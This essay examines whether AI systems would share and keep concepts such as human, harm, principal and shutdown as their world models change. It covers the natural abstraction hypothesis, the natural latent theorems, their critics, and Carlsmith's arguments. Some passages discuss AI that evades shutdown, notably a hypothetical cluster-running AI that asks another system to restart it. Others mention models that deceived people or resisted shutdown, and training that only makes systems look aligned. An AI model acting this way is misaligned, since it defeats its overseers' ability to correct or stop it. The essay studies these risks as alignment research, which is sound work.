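# Are humans, agents, harm and off-switches natural abstractions? Whether AI systems would share these concepts and keep them as they learn

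## The question and the ideas it rests on

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different learners that model the same world will arrive at much the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world favours those concepts over others. AI safety researchers care about this because many plans for keeping an AI system under control rely on a few human concepts. Under these plans, the system should not harm humans, should listen to particular people, and should let them turn it off. Nobody knows whether a system that understood the world much better than people do would still use the concepts "harm", "human" or "off".

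Suppose a company trains an AI to run the computing cluster behind several hospitals, and also trains it to let its operators switch it off. At first the AI models the cluster in terms a technician would recognise, such as operators at consoles, machines that are on or off, and failures that would harm patients. After another year of learning, it predicts the cluster far better by tracking signed instructions, the processes that issue them, and the saved states from which any process can restart. The instructions come from people, from scripts that people wrote years ago, and from other AI systems, and nothing in the new model is obviously an operator. No process is ever quite off, since a saved copy can resume in a moment. Harm is now represented by several hundred variables about hospital traffic. The AI still has its training about the off-switch, but it is no longer clear what that training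 refers to.

The AI's world model is what it has learned about how things work, which it uses to predict and plan. Its ontology is the set of concepts its world model uses. At the start these included operators and consoles, and a year later they included signatures and saved states. A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers to explain what it observes, such as the temperature behind many thermometer readings. "Operator" was a latent variable in the early model because the AI observed only keystrokes and log-ins, which were easier to predict by assuming that a person produced them. The change from the early concepts to the later ones is an ontological shift, a change in ontology that can leave goals stated in the old concepts without a clear meaning.

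The "can" in that definition matters. When people first looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, they still regarded the same things as trees, even though their beliefs about what trees were made of had changed a lot.

A goal written into a machine may lose its meaning when the machine's model of the world changes. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, works through the standard example of an AI whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the AI's model, a carbon atom is a basic element, an object of type 6, and diamond is any type-6 object bound to four other type-6 objects. Then the AI learns nuclear physics, and its best model no longer contains any basic element of type 6. A person would say that carbon was "really" a nucleus with six protons all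 along and carry on. According to Arbital, nobody has a formula that makes a machine do this. Even with this commonsense fix, the old goal doesn't settle some questions, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this situation an ontological crisis.

The Arbital entry illustrates the problem with diamonds and new physics, but predicts that it will arise much earlier than that example suggests, as soon as a system finds a more efficient way to represent what it already knows, as happened in the cluster. The entry also considers having the AI ask its programmers whenever it is unsure how to reinterpret a goal. This fails if the shift has also blurred the AI's concept of "programmer", because the AI then does not know whom to ask.

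### The hypothesis in three parts

An independent researcher, John Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, set out the hypothesis in April of that year and split it into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer variables than the system itself holds all the information about it that is relevant far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
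- Convergence: a wide variety of learners form and use approximately the same summaries.

Abstractability is easiest to see in a gas. If many balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about where they started grows with each collision until their individual positions and speeds can't be predicted. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, so an observer at a distance can learn those and very little else. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to its angle of rotation. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, a full atomic description of a wheel takes more than 10^26 numbers, while a description of its shape and motion takes only a handful. "Far away" covers causal and conceptual distance as well as physical distance, and it depends on the system,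 ranging from a few centimetres for a fly to thousands of kilometres for the sun.

Few people would dispute some version of this for gases and gears, but it is less obvious for operators and hospitals. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* adds the example of a sled on a slope, where perhaps a dozen variables out of billions are enough to determine the sled's speed, and generalises to every domain of science. One early reader objected in the comments on the post that the social sciences are an exception, and that ideas such as corrigibility look more like social science than mechanics. (Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people it answers to, without resisting or manipulating them.) The objection seems right, though limited, since all of the founding examples come from physics and engineering and most of the concepts needed for safety do not.

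Wentworth's favourite evidence for human-compatibility is how children learn words. In a 2022 interview on episode 15 of the podcast AXRP, he pointed out that there are so many possible rules for sorting images into "apple" and "not apple" that picking one by brute force would take something like two to the power of a million examples. A child needs only one or two, so the child must already have a fairly short list of candidate concepts before hearing the word. This is good evidence that humans share such a list, but much weaker evidence that an AI would share it, since children's brains are all built to nearly the same plan.

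Convergence is the claim that matters most for safety. Wentworth hoped to turn it into theorems, but at the start it was the least developed claim. When the AXRP interviewer asked which minds the hypothesis covers, Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not address that yet. Since then, researchers have proved theorems about "natural latents" and measured trained networks. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one model can always recover these latent variables from another. The measurements led in 2024 to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that more capable networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

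Wentworth does not take convergence to mean that every mind will have every natural concept. People who have lived only on a tropical island have no concept of snow and don't need one. In the same discussion, he claims that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with clear gaps between them, so two people's concepts of snow cannot differ by an arbitrarily small amount. If he is right, a rough indication of a concept is enough to pick it out.

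John Maxwell, another participant in that discussion, distinguished two versions of the hypothesis, one stronger than the other. In the stronger, "unique" version, each subject has one natural set of concepts, and humans and AI systems both arrive at it. In the "useful" version, many sets would work, but few enough that a search through an AI's concepts would probably find the human ones. Maxwell believed only the useful version and was still optimistic. The difference matters a lot for the cluster, because if only the useful version is true, the AI might have a good concept of an operator among several alternatives, and someone would have to find it and check that it was the right one.

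This bears on ontological shifts because the AI before its year of learning and the AI after it are, in effect, two different learners in one environment. If nearly any competent learner there would form the concept "operator", the later system should have it too, perhaps in finer detail and in a different internal code. The old goal would then have something to attach to, though it might not attach.

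### Buried, represented, acted on

When people say a model "knows" what a human is, they may mean any of three things, and switching between these meanings causes a good deal of confusion.

The weakest sense is that the information is somewhere in the model. *Alignment By Default*, an earlier essay by Wentworth, describes a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It predicts everything they do, so it contains all the information about them, including what they value. But nothing in the simulation marks which molecules make up a person. To use the concept "human", for instance to state a goal about humans, one would still need a way to translate from molecules to people, which the simulation does not supply. Predictive power alone therefore guarantees only that the information is somewhere in the model.

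A stronger sense is that the model represents the concept simply. A neural network's representation of an input or a concept is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it. A simple representation might be the activity of a single neuron, or a direction, meaning a line in the space of possible activity patterns along which one concept varies. Many networks have a representation this simple for "tree", even though nobody trained them to find trees. The essay's explanation is that real systems lack the capacity to pass molecule-level detail around, so they have to compress it, and a natural abstraction is the compression that keeps the information that matters at a distance. This mechanism is plausible, but it depends on memory and computing power being scarce. The molecular simulation needs no concept of a tree because it has memory to spare, and the pressure to form one would presumably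 ease as memory and computing power grew.

An observer also cannot infer from a system's good behaviour that its internal representations are simple. On AXRP, Wentworth described a system that could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out, with what looks like noise in between. He does not expect training to produce such systems, because he thinks it favours solutions that keep working when the data or the parameters change a little. His expectation depends on this view of training, since competence alone would not rule such systems out.

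The strongest sense is that the model's representation of the concept steers what it does. *Alignment By Default* estimates how likely a system is to learn a concept and then act on it, for the harder case of human values. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If that happened, he gave only a 10 to 20% chance that later training on human feedback would lead the system to use that embedding as its target. He put the whole path at about 10%. These are one person's guesses from years ago, and there is no reason to rely on the exact figures. Still, Wentworth, who proposed the hypothesis, placed most of the risk in the second step, which the hypothesis does not cover.

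In the cluster, the later model can predict what the night-shift technician will type, so it certainly contains information about the operator. It represents the operator simply if some compact internal signal distinguishes instructions that come from a person in charge from other instructions. It acts on the concept if its response to a shutdown command depends on that signal. The natural abstraction hypothesis concerns only simple representation, so it could be true of an AI that identified its operators without error and ignored them.

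### The concepts a modest safety goal needs

A modest safety goal, such as "do not harm humans, and shut down when your principals tell you to", requires only a few concepts. The AI does not have to share human values in general. AISafety.info considers any specific conception of value, such as ancient Athenian virtue ethics, unlikely to be a natural abstraction, but is more hopeful about narrower targets such as corrigibility.

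An agent is something that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Physics includes no boundary between an agent and its surroundings, so that boundary is itself an abstraction. A human is a member of a biological species, and *Alignment By Default* treats "human" as natural in the same way as "tree", because the concept summarises what we can learn about distant humans from observing one. A principal is a person or body whose instructions an AI is meant to follow, which is a role that someone can hold and later lose. Harm is a change that leaves someone worse off, so identifying it requires a comparison with how they would otherwise have fared and a standard for what counts as worse. Shutdown is the halting of the AI at its principals' request. This is clear enough for a single machine that can be unplugged, but much less clear for a system that has copies and backups and has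 handed tasks to other systems.

Off-switches and job titles could still be natural abstractions even though people invented them. Philosophers disagree about whether artefacts can be natural kinds, but Wentworth calls a water bottle a natural abstraction, given the universe we live in.

The goal needs all of these concepts to last, because none can replace another. An AI that understands shutdown well but has no stable concept of its principals might obey a stop command from anyone, or from no one. A concept whose boundary shifts slightly may be more dangerous than one that disappears, because the system keeps behaving well until it meets a case that falls inside one boundary but outside the other. If the concepts do last, and advanced systems represent them simply, then controlling those systems is largely a matter of finding the concepts inside them and building a goal from them. AISafety.info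 adds that a system lacking a natural concept could still be taught it with little data.

There are three main views on whether AI systems will have these concepts. Wentworth expects that they mostly will, because the structure of the world leads any capable learner to them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, expects an AI to think in concepts of its own. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* quotes his expectation that it will be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". The third view, which Maxwell had already sketched in 2021, is that models share human concepts because they learn from things humans made. For example, a system that has to predict the English caption under a photograph has to interpret the photograph using concepts that English can express.

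## When two minds must share a concept: the natural latent theorems

Wentworth has some mathematics to support his expectation that AI systems will share many human concepts. The fullest version so far is in the 2025 paper on natural latents, where Wentworth and Lorell ask when one mind can be sure that another mind's concepts contain its own, knowing only the other mind's predictions. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have quite different internal structures, so Wentworth and Lorell work out what conditions are needed besides matching predictions.

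### Two agents, one set of predictions

Alice and Bob are Bayesian agents, meaning that they hold their beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence. Each has built a model of the same environment. They can observe two parts of it, X₁ and X₂, which might be a camera picture and a computer log, or the same room at noon and at midnight. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂, but their models may use completely different latent variables to calculate those probabilities.

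*Why Care About Natural Latents?* gives a simple example. Alice thinks a long list of numbers came from rolls of one biased die. Bob models the same list with a large, messy neural network. They would offer the same odds on any bet about the numbers, but nothing in Bob's network is labelled "bias".

Alice wants to know whether her latent, Λᴬ, is a function of Bob's latent, Λᴮ, so that anyone who knew the value of Λᴮ could work out the value of Λᴬ. She can't look inside Bob, so she wants this to hold for every latent he might be using. The only restriction is that Bob's latent must fully explain why X₁ and X₂ are related.

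### Mediation and redundancy

That restriction on Bob is mediation. A latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once you know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Rolls of a die with an unknown bias are a standard example. Early rolls help you predict later ones, but only because they reveal the bias. If you already knew the bias, they would be no help.

Redundancy means that each observable alone determines the latent, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). The paper's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows.

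A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is at least approximately a natural latent. It is redundant across chunks of the gas because any chunk that holds many molecules gives a precise estimate of it. It also mediates between distant chunks because collisions scramble everything else. Once you know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk don't help you predict those in a distant chunk.

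Exact independence is rare outside textbooks, so the paper also has approximate forms, with errors measured in bits. Entropy, written H, is the average uncertainty about a quantity: 1 bit for a fair coin flip, 0 for something already known. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each observable, which means that very little uncertainty about Λ remains after you see just one of them. For mediation, the paper uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The condition is

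D_KL( P[Λ, X₁, X₂] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ] ) ≤ ε

With two observables, the left-hand side is the number of bits that X₁ still gives you about X₂ after you know Λ.

### Why a mediator fixes anything redundant

Everything else follows from one short theorem: if Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

This follows because X₁ and X₂ are independent once the value of Λ is fixed, so any function of X₁ is then independent of any function of X₂. Λ′ equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), so it is independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

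In the approximate case the errors simply add up:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The factor of two is there because the redundancy error enters once for each observable.

Wentworth and Lorell work this through for a coin. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before starting, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always have the same one unless the coin is very close to fair. With 1,000 flips, Carol can locate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt only for biases within about 0.03 of a half. These make up some 6% of the possibilities, and each contributes roughly 1 bit of uncertainty. The exact calculation gives 0.058 bits, so the theorem guarantees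 that the bias determines Carol's median to within about 0.12 bits. The median is not a natural latent, though. Knowing that both medians were heads leaves open whether the coin lands heads 60% or 90% of the time, so the first batch still helps to predict the second.

The translation result now follows. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and any latent that mediates determines a redundant one. Bob's latent mediates, so it determines Alice's.

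The converse also holds, though it is less expected. If Alice's latent mediates and she can guarantee the translation for every possible Bob, then her latent must be natural. One possible Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ trivially mediates, since once you know X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Another possible Bob uses X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover both of them, so her latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

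The converse shows only that if a concept is not redundant, some conceivable mind lacks it. That mind could be as strange as a Bob whose only concept is the raw camera picture. The minds that people actually build might still all have the concept for some other reason, such as having learned from the same records.

The forward direction needs only that Alice's latent is redundant and that Bob's mediates. Requiring Alice's latent to mediate as well rules out trivial cases. For example, a "latent" that always equals seven is a function of everything, so it translates perfectly into any mind.

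If both agents have natural latents over the same two observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same concept encoded differently. In the die example, suppose a researcher finds activity patterns in Bob's network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* explains that Alice can then be sure those patterns encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher instead finds patterns that can be estimated from either set of 100 numbers alone, Alice knows that the bias determines them, though they might encode only part of it, such as how often the die shows a one or a two. Patterns that meet both conditions encode exactly what Alice calls the bias.

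### A camera and a log

A small example shows how much accuracy the guarantee needs. A machine is off half the time, so whether it is off is one fair bit. A camera and a log each record whether it is off. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent.

Mediation holds exactly, because once you know whether the machine is off, the camera's mistakes are no guide to the log's mistakes. Redundancy depends on the accuracy. The uncertainty that remains after one reading is

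H(Λ | Xᵢ) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the theorem guarantees that the uncertainty left by Bob's latent is at most twice this.

| Accuracy of each source | Uncertainty after one reading (bits) | Guaranteed ceiling given Bob's latent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| 89% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 1.76 |

There was only 1 bit of uncertainty to begin with, so the bound guarantees nothing when accuracy is 89% or lower. A tighter bound would not help much at 70%, because Bob could use the camera reading as his latent, which would leave 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the machine was off. At 99% the bound is useful, but it limits only the average uncertainty. An average of 0.16 bits would allow a latent that settled the question in most cases but left it completely uncertain in about one case in six. Someone relying on an off-switch would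 want to know which cases those were, and the bound does not identify them.

The error bound grows with the number of separate observables, so the paper recommends grouping many weak observations into two large bundles, such as splitting 1,000 rolls of a die into two sets of 500. Twenty-five independent readings at 70% accuracy together leave about 0.07 bits of uncertainty, slightly less than one reading at 99%, so two banks of twenty-five poor cameras would do as well as one good camera and one good log. This depends on the errors being independent once you know the machine's state. If a power cut disables the camera and also corrupts the log, their errors are related, so "off" no longer mediates by itself and a full explanation would also need "power cut".

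### When the world supplies a natural latent

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, or even a good approximation to one. For an exact natural latent to exist, X₁ and X₂ must always agree on some quantity, so that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1. This redundancy condition is already strict, and mediation also requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent once you know that quantity's value.

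*A visual guide to natural latents* illustrates this with a field of red tulips under a metre tall and yellow sunflowers over a metre and a half tall. Colour and height are strongly related across the whole field but unrelated within each species, and either one is enough to identify the species. Species is therefore a natural latent between colour and height. Human height and weight are also related, but no useful feature of someone's height can be inferred with certainty from their weight, so there is no exact natural latent between them.

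Many natural latents should come from things that last. Wentworth and Lorell describe systems in which one part of the state stays fixed over a long period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. For example, if a marble rattles around in one of two deep bowls for an hour, its position within the bowl becomes unpredictable, but it stays in the same bowl. Which bowl holds the marble is therefore a natural latent between its state now and its state in an hour. Identity over time might work similarly, at least for objects that keep their important properties while their details change.

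Some definitions have a looser redundancy condition. The visual guide requires only that, once you know one observable, the latent adds no information about the other, so the latent can contain some randomness of its own. For a while it was unclear whether this allowed any fundamentally new latents. In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a computer-checked proof that whenever a latent meets the looser conditions, another meets the strict ones, with a total error at most a fixed multiple of the original's. The multiple was 1,771 at first, and later work reduced it to 96. The result is reassuring in principle, but even with a multiple of 96, a total error of 0.01 bits could grow to almost a full bit.

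Everyday concepts are probably more complicated than any of these examples. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that words like "car" and "tree" will correspond to structures built from several latents, each of which is natural only once the others are known. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses concepts with parts, and *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, from March 2026, works out how the two theories are connected. Its example is 36 points on a plane that fall into four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A good model has one variable for the centre of each cluster, one for the centre of each group, and one for the shape that all the clusters share.

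Condensation scores a model by taking any subset of the points, adding up the entropy of every variable that contributes to it, and comparing the total with the entropy of the subset itself. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones does badly on most subsets, because it mixes the information about any one cluster with everything else. Two models with perfect scores agree on each concept, provided the concept includes the broader variables above it. For a cluster, that means its centre together with the centre of its group and the common shape. The natural latent result is the special case with only one variable. When the scores are imperfect, some of a concept's information can end up in neighbouring concepts, and Alice may need a larger set of Bob's variables to recover one of hers. This guarantee is weaker, but it covers concepts much more like the ones people use.

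### Concepts that outlast a theory

The theorem doesn't require Alice and Bob to be alive at the same time. Alice could be a physicist today and Bob a physicist in two centuries, with a theory nobody has thought of yet. If today's theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the future theory has latents that explain everything connecting those parts, then any natural latent in today's theory is a function of the future theory's latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts are likely to survive. They have in mind cases like general relativity, which has to reduce to Newtonian gravity under the conditions where Newton's theory worked.

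Alice and Bob could also be one AI system before and after a year of learning, such as the one running the hospitals' computing cluster. If its early concept of "off" was redundant across the console and the log, and the later model still explains why the console and the log agree, then the later model contains "off" however much its other concepts have changed. Engineers could check the redundancy in advance, without knowing anything about the later model. This is the theory's strongest argument for expecting safety concepts to survive an ontological shift. It applies best to the early shifts that Arbital describes, in which a system's predictions stay the same and only its latents change.

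The theorem applies less well when the system learns to predict better, because it assumes that the two agents make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about the rest of the world, so an AI could know far more chemistry than its operators and still agree with them about what a console will show. But the paper allows for error only in mediation and redundancy, and this allowance does not in general cover predictions that nearly match. A system that has become better at predicting the console no longer quite agrees with its earlier self about what it will show.

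The world can also change, and the visual guide stresses that a latent is natural only relative to a body of data. If somebody painted every tulip blue, the old way of sorting flowers would need revising. Similarly, "off" is redundant across the console and the log only while the two agree, and they might stop agreeing as saved copies that can resume elsewhere become more common.

### What critics found missing

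Most of the published criticism concerns earlier theorems, in which Wentworth described natural abstractions as the information that survives a very long chain of intermediate variables, or endless random resampling of a system's parts. In 2023 Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote out formal proofs of some of the results and listed what they thought was missing. Nate Soares, who had worked on similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a more exasperated review.

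They all objected to the reliance on infinity. Chan and his co-authors pointed out that a gear's rotation speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in noise by the time its effects reach another galaxy, so theorems about the infinite limit leave out just the sort of abstraction people care about. Soares tried to apply one theorem to windows and found that it held only for infinitely many variables, whereas the number of windows is finite. Wentworth largely accepted the objection. In an earlier write-up of the mathematics, he and Lorell described the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The 2025 paper answers the objection completely. Its theorems need only two observables, have full proofs, and come with an error bound that anyone can calculate, as with the camera and the log.

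Soares also objected that one of the theorems assumed what most needed explaining, which is that a small summary of a complex system exists at all. The 2025 paper partly answers this by stating exactly when a natural latent exists, but it does not show how often those conditions hold. For concepts such as harm, whether they hold has to be argued case by case.

The objection about the choice of variables still stands. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagine two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist might equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the redundancy disappears, although the description contains the same information. Wentworth replied that physics is local, which strongly favours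 dividing the world into separate regions of space and time. The critics were not persuaded, since physicists commonly use centre of mass. The 2025 paper assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide up what they observe.

The result depends heavily on this assumption, as the camera and the log show. Suppose Bob records the camera reading and, instead of the log, whether the log disagrees with the camera. This loses no information and would be a sensible way to save storage. But because the machine is off exactly half the time and the errors are independent, the camera reading and the record of disagreements are independent of each other. That leaves no relationship for a latent to explain, so Bob can predict everything just as well without a concept of "off".

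The 2025 paper doesn't deal with encoding either. It guarantees only that the other model contains the information about a shared concept somewhere. Chan and his co-authors give the example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even though its output contains all the information in its input. Bob's latent might determine "off" in this sense, yet a researcher looking for "off" among Bob's concepts would find only noise. Wentworth agreed that this was a gap.

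The theorems don't show that a trained network uses natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system with limited capacity should tend to pass it along. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so a system that must cope with losing any single input should tend to track it. Both reasons are plausible, but they depend on the pressures a particular system faces in training. Soares suspected that once the definition was loose enough to include windows, there would be a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it noticed. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to one pair of observables at a time and the world contains an enormous number of pairs. Chan, Lang and Jenner thought that experiments on real networks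 would settle more of this than further theorems would.

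## The view that AI systems will hold the concepts safety needs

In 2020, five years before the natural latents paper, Wentworth argued informally in *Alignment By Default* that trained networks would come to share many human concepts. His argument is that a system with limited capacity can't track every molecule in a forest, so it has to work with summaries. The exact positions of a tree's molecules affect the air around it, but the air's random motion soon swamps that influence, so someone across the field can't use it. Only the summary "tree" remains, and "human" is the same kind of summary.

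Human values look like a harder case, since they evolved from whatever happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth answers that trees are also products of evolutionary accidents, and "tree" is still a natural abstraction. On this account, humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns. The summary "human" contains a lot of information that splits approximately into components, and values are one of them. This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Anyone can see how a tree branches, but people's values have to be inferred from what they do and say, and different observers infer different values.

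### The odds, and a later correction

Wentworth's 70% estimate is for this part of the argument, and his 10 to 20% estimate is for a further step, in which training on human feedback makes the system's concept of human values its target.

The further step is difficult because feedback is only ever a proxy. Raters reward what looks good to them, so a learner starting from nothing would learn to please raters. But a learner that starts from a network with a ready-made concept of human values can easily score well by using that concept. Wentworth hopes that noise in the feedback will keep the learner using it. For that to happen, the data has to be good enough to show that the concept fits, but too poor to reveal exactly how the raters behave. Wentworth concedes that there may be no range of data quality that meets both conditions. If there is one, it presumably narrows as models improve, because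 a better model needs less data to work out how its raters behave. The failure Wentworth most expected was that training would shape the system to look as though it worked.

Multiplying the two estimates gives 7 to 14%, hence the overall figure of about 10%. Wentworth halved that figure for the long term because the first aligned system would have to help align its successors, and nobody would know for sure that it was aligned.

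Wentworth later complained that nearly everyone had misread the essay. Wentworth was confident that the inputs to human values, the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other humans, are natural abstractions. Wentworth was much less sure about values themselves, since cultures disagree about values far more than about what counts as a tree. In a later discussion, Wentworth said the 70% estimate had covered both the claim about inputs and the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and raised it to at least 85%.

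This doesn't fit the essay very well, because the sentence containing the 70% is about values. If Wentworth is unsure that the system would have a simple concept of human values, the overall 10% also looks too high for full human values, because the 10 to 20% assumed that the system already had such a concept for training to use. The correction is good news for a goal that is only about humans and machines.

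### Why a modest target might fare better

A goal such as "do not harm humans, and shut down when your principals tell you to" mostly refers to the kinds of things Wentworth was confident about. If "human values" means the conclusions an ideal philosopher would reach after very long reflection, one reviewer of *Alignment By Default* would not recognise the concept even after seeing ten examples. But most people would understand what switching off a machine means after seeing ten examples of someone doing it.

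The same reviewer explained why a few examples can be enough. If someone who doesn't speak your language points at one power outlet and then at another, you will assume they mean power outlets. The concept "places to keep a screwdriver away from" also fits the examples, but it won't occur to you. The reviewer therefore treats naturalness as a matter of degree. People can form the concept "head or thumb but no other body part", but they wouldn't use it to make sense of a picture.

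The concepts a learner forms depend on the learner as well as the world. According to the reviewer, brains pick out patterns that recur, that stay in one region of space and time, and that are built from smaller patterns close together. Image networks do this to a lesser extent, and the reviewer expects future systems to do it more. This gives some reason to expect AI systems to learn "human" and "machine", but less reason to expect them to learn "principal", because nothing about a person's body marks them as the one in charge.

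A modest goal also depends on fewer concepts, so it has fewer ways to fail. If each concept had an independent 95% chance of carrying over to an AI, the chance that all of them did would be 77% for five concepts and 8% for fifty. The numbers are only illustrative because real concepts are surely not independent, but relying on more concepts is still riskier.

Researchers who want to find a concept inside a network have another reason to look for a modest one, such as "human", rather than human values. Wentworth worried that nobody would recognise an embedding of human values if they saw one, because nobody knows whether values are a ranking of outcomes or something quite different. "Human" is a class of objects, so researchers can test a candidate representation on photographs and descriptions of people.

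Even a slightly wrong concept might be good enough. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues this in *How Human-like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. His intuition is that sorting new photographs into cats and non-cats tolerates more error in the concept than producing the most cat-like image possible. Most photographs are nowhere near the boundary of the concept, whereas a search for the highest score tends to end up wherever the concept is wrong.

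Carlsmith thinks a modest safety goal is more like sorting, because the AI has to recognise and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, but does not have to produce the most obedient action conceivable. An AI that cares about "schmonesty" instead of honesty, a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases, may still be honest in the unusual situations that matter. Honest people probably also disagree about strange hypothetical cases, and this is seldom a reason to distrust them.

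This is a fair reply to the worry that any shift in a concept's boundary is dangerous, but it works only if the AI isn't searching for gaps. Suppose the AI that runs the hospitals' computing cluster is told to keep the service running and not to resist shutdown, but its concept of resisting leaves out asking another system to restart it later. The omission would hardly ever matter in plans picked at random, but it would often matter in plans chosen because they keep the service running. Carlsmith regards this problem, usually called the "nearest unblocked neighbor", as one of the biggest obstacles to building an AI that accepts correction. Carlsmith's answer is partly to limit what the AI can do, so that it can exploit fewer gaps.

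### Concepts that come before motives

Carlsmith also argues from the order in which AI systems learn things, in reply to a comparison that Yudkowsky and Soares often make between AI training and natural selection. Selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, but humans ended up wanting many other things instead. Carlsmith points out that selection could not have made humans care about "inclusive genetic fitness" (roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives), because no human had the concept until quite recently.

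Language models, by contrast, learn human concepts before most of the training that shapes their behavior. They are first pretrained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and to do this well they have to grasp what people mean by "helpfulness", "harmlessness" and "honesty". Carlsmith thinks these concepts are more likely to end up structuring a model's motives because they are already available when the later training begins.

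The claim is only that this is "more likely". Nobody who holds this view thinks that having a concept of harm will make an AI care about harm. Carlsmith repeats the old phrase "the genie knows but doesn't care" to describe an AI that has the concept but doesn't care about harm.

Carlsmith offers some evidence that AI systems have these concepts. Researchers who look inside networks often find representations that people recognise, though Carlsmith admits that these are the ones researchers are most likely to notice. Fairly simple training on human feedback has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. The misbehaviour recorded by the time the essay appeared was also mostly easy to understand. Models had deceived people or resisted shutdown, but usually to finish a task or to be helpful, and Carlsmith knew of no especially worrying case in which a model had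 gone rogue to pursue a strange, inhuman goal. These cases suggest that the models had the relevant concepts and acted badly anyway.

However, Carlsmith only partly supports the optimistic view. He finds it quite plausible that current models' motives would look very alien if anyone properly understood them, and he describes some published transcripts of models' reasoning as creepy. The argument from order also depends on how a system is trained. A system that learned mostly by trial and error, with little human writing, might form its motives before it had any concept of honesty.

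### Describing the wanted character in words

If models already have the concepts, a developer can describe what it wants in ordinary language. Anthropic does this in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character the company wants its Claude models to have and which it uses in training. Askell and colleagues use words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, since Claude was trained on so much human text. Unless they specify otherwise, they intend an ethical term to mean whatever it normally means in context.

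Askell and colleagues treat the concepts in a modest safety goal the same way. They identify Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users. They list kinds of harm, including physical, psychological and financial harm, and factors to weigh, such as how likely the harm is, whether it is reversible and whether the person consented. They don't try to say exactly where harm begins. They also ask Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate principals to correct it, retrain it or shut it down.

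The instruction relies heavily on the word "legitimate". Thieves who steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) do not become its principals, and neither do Anthropic employees who try to bypass the company's official processes. No rulebook could list every improper way of gaining control, so the instruction works only if Claude's idea of legitimacy is already close to a person's.

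Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, offer a reason why a description in words might work. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, the description only has to pick out a character the model can already play, which is much easier than building one from nothing. It could also pick out the wrong one. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself from blame than about meeting the person's needs. Such a model would be using a very human concept of character, with bad results.

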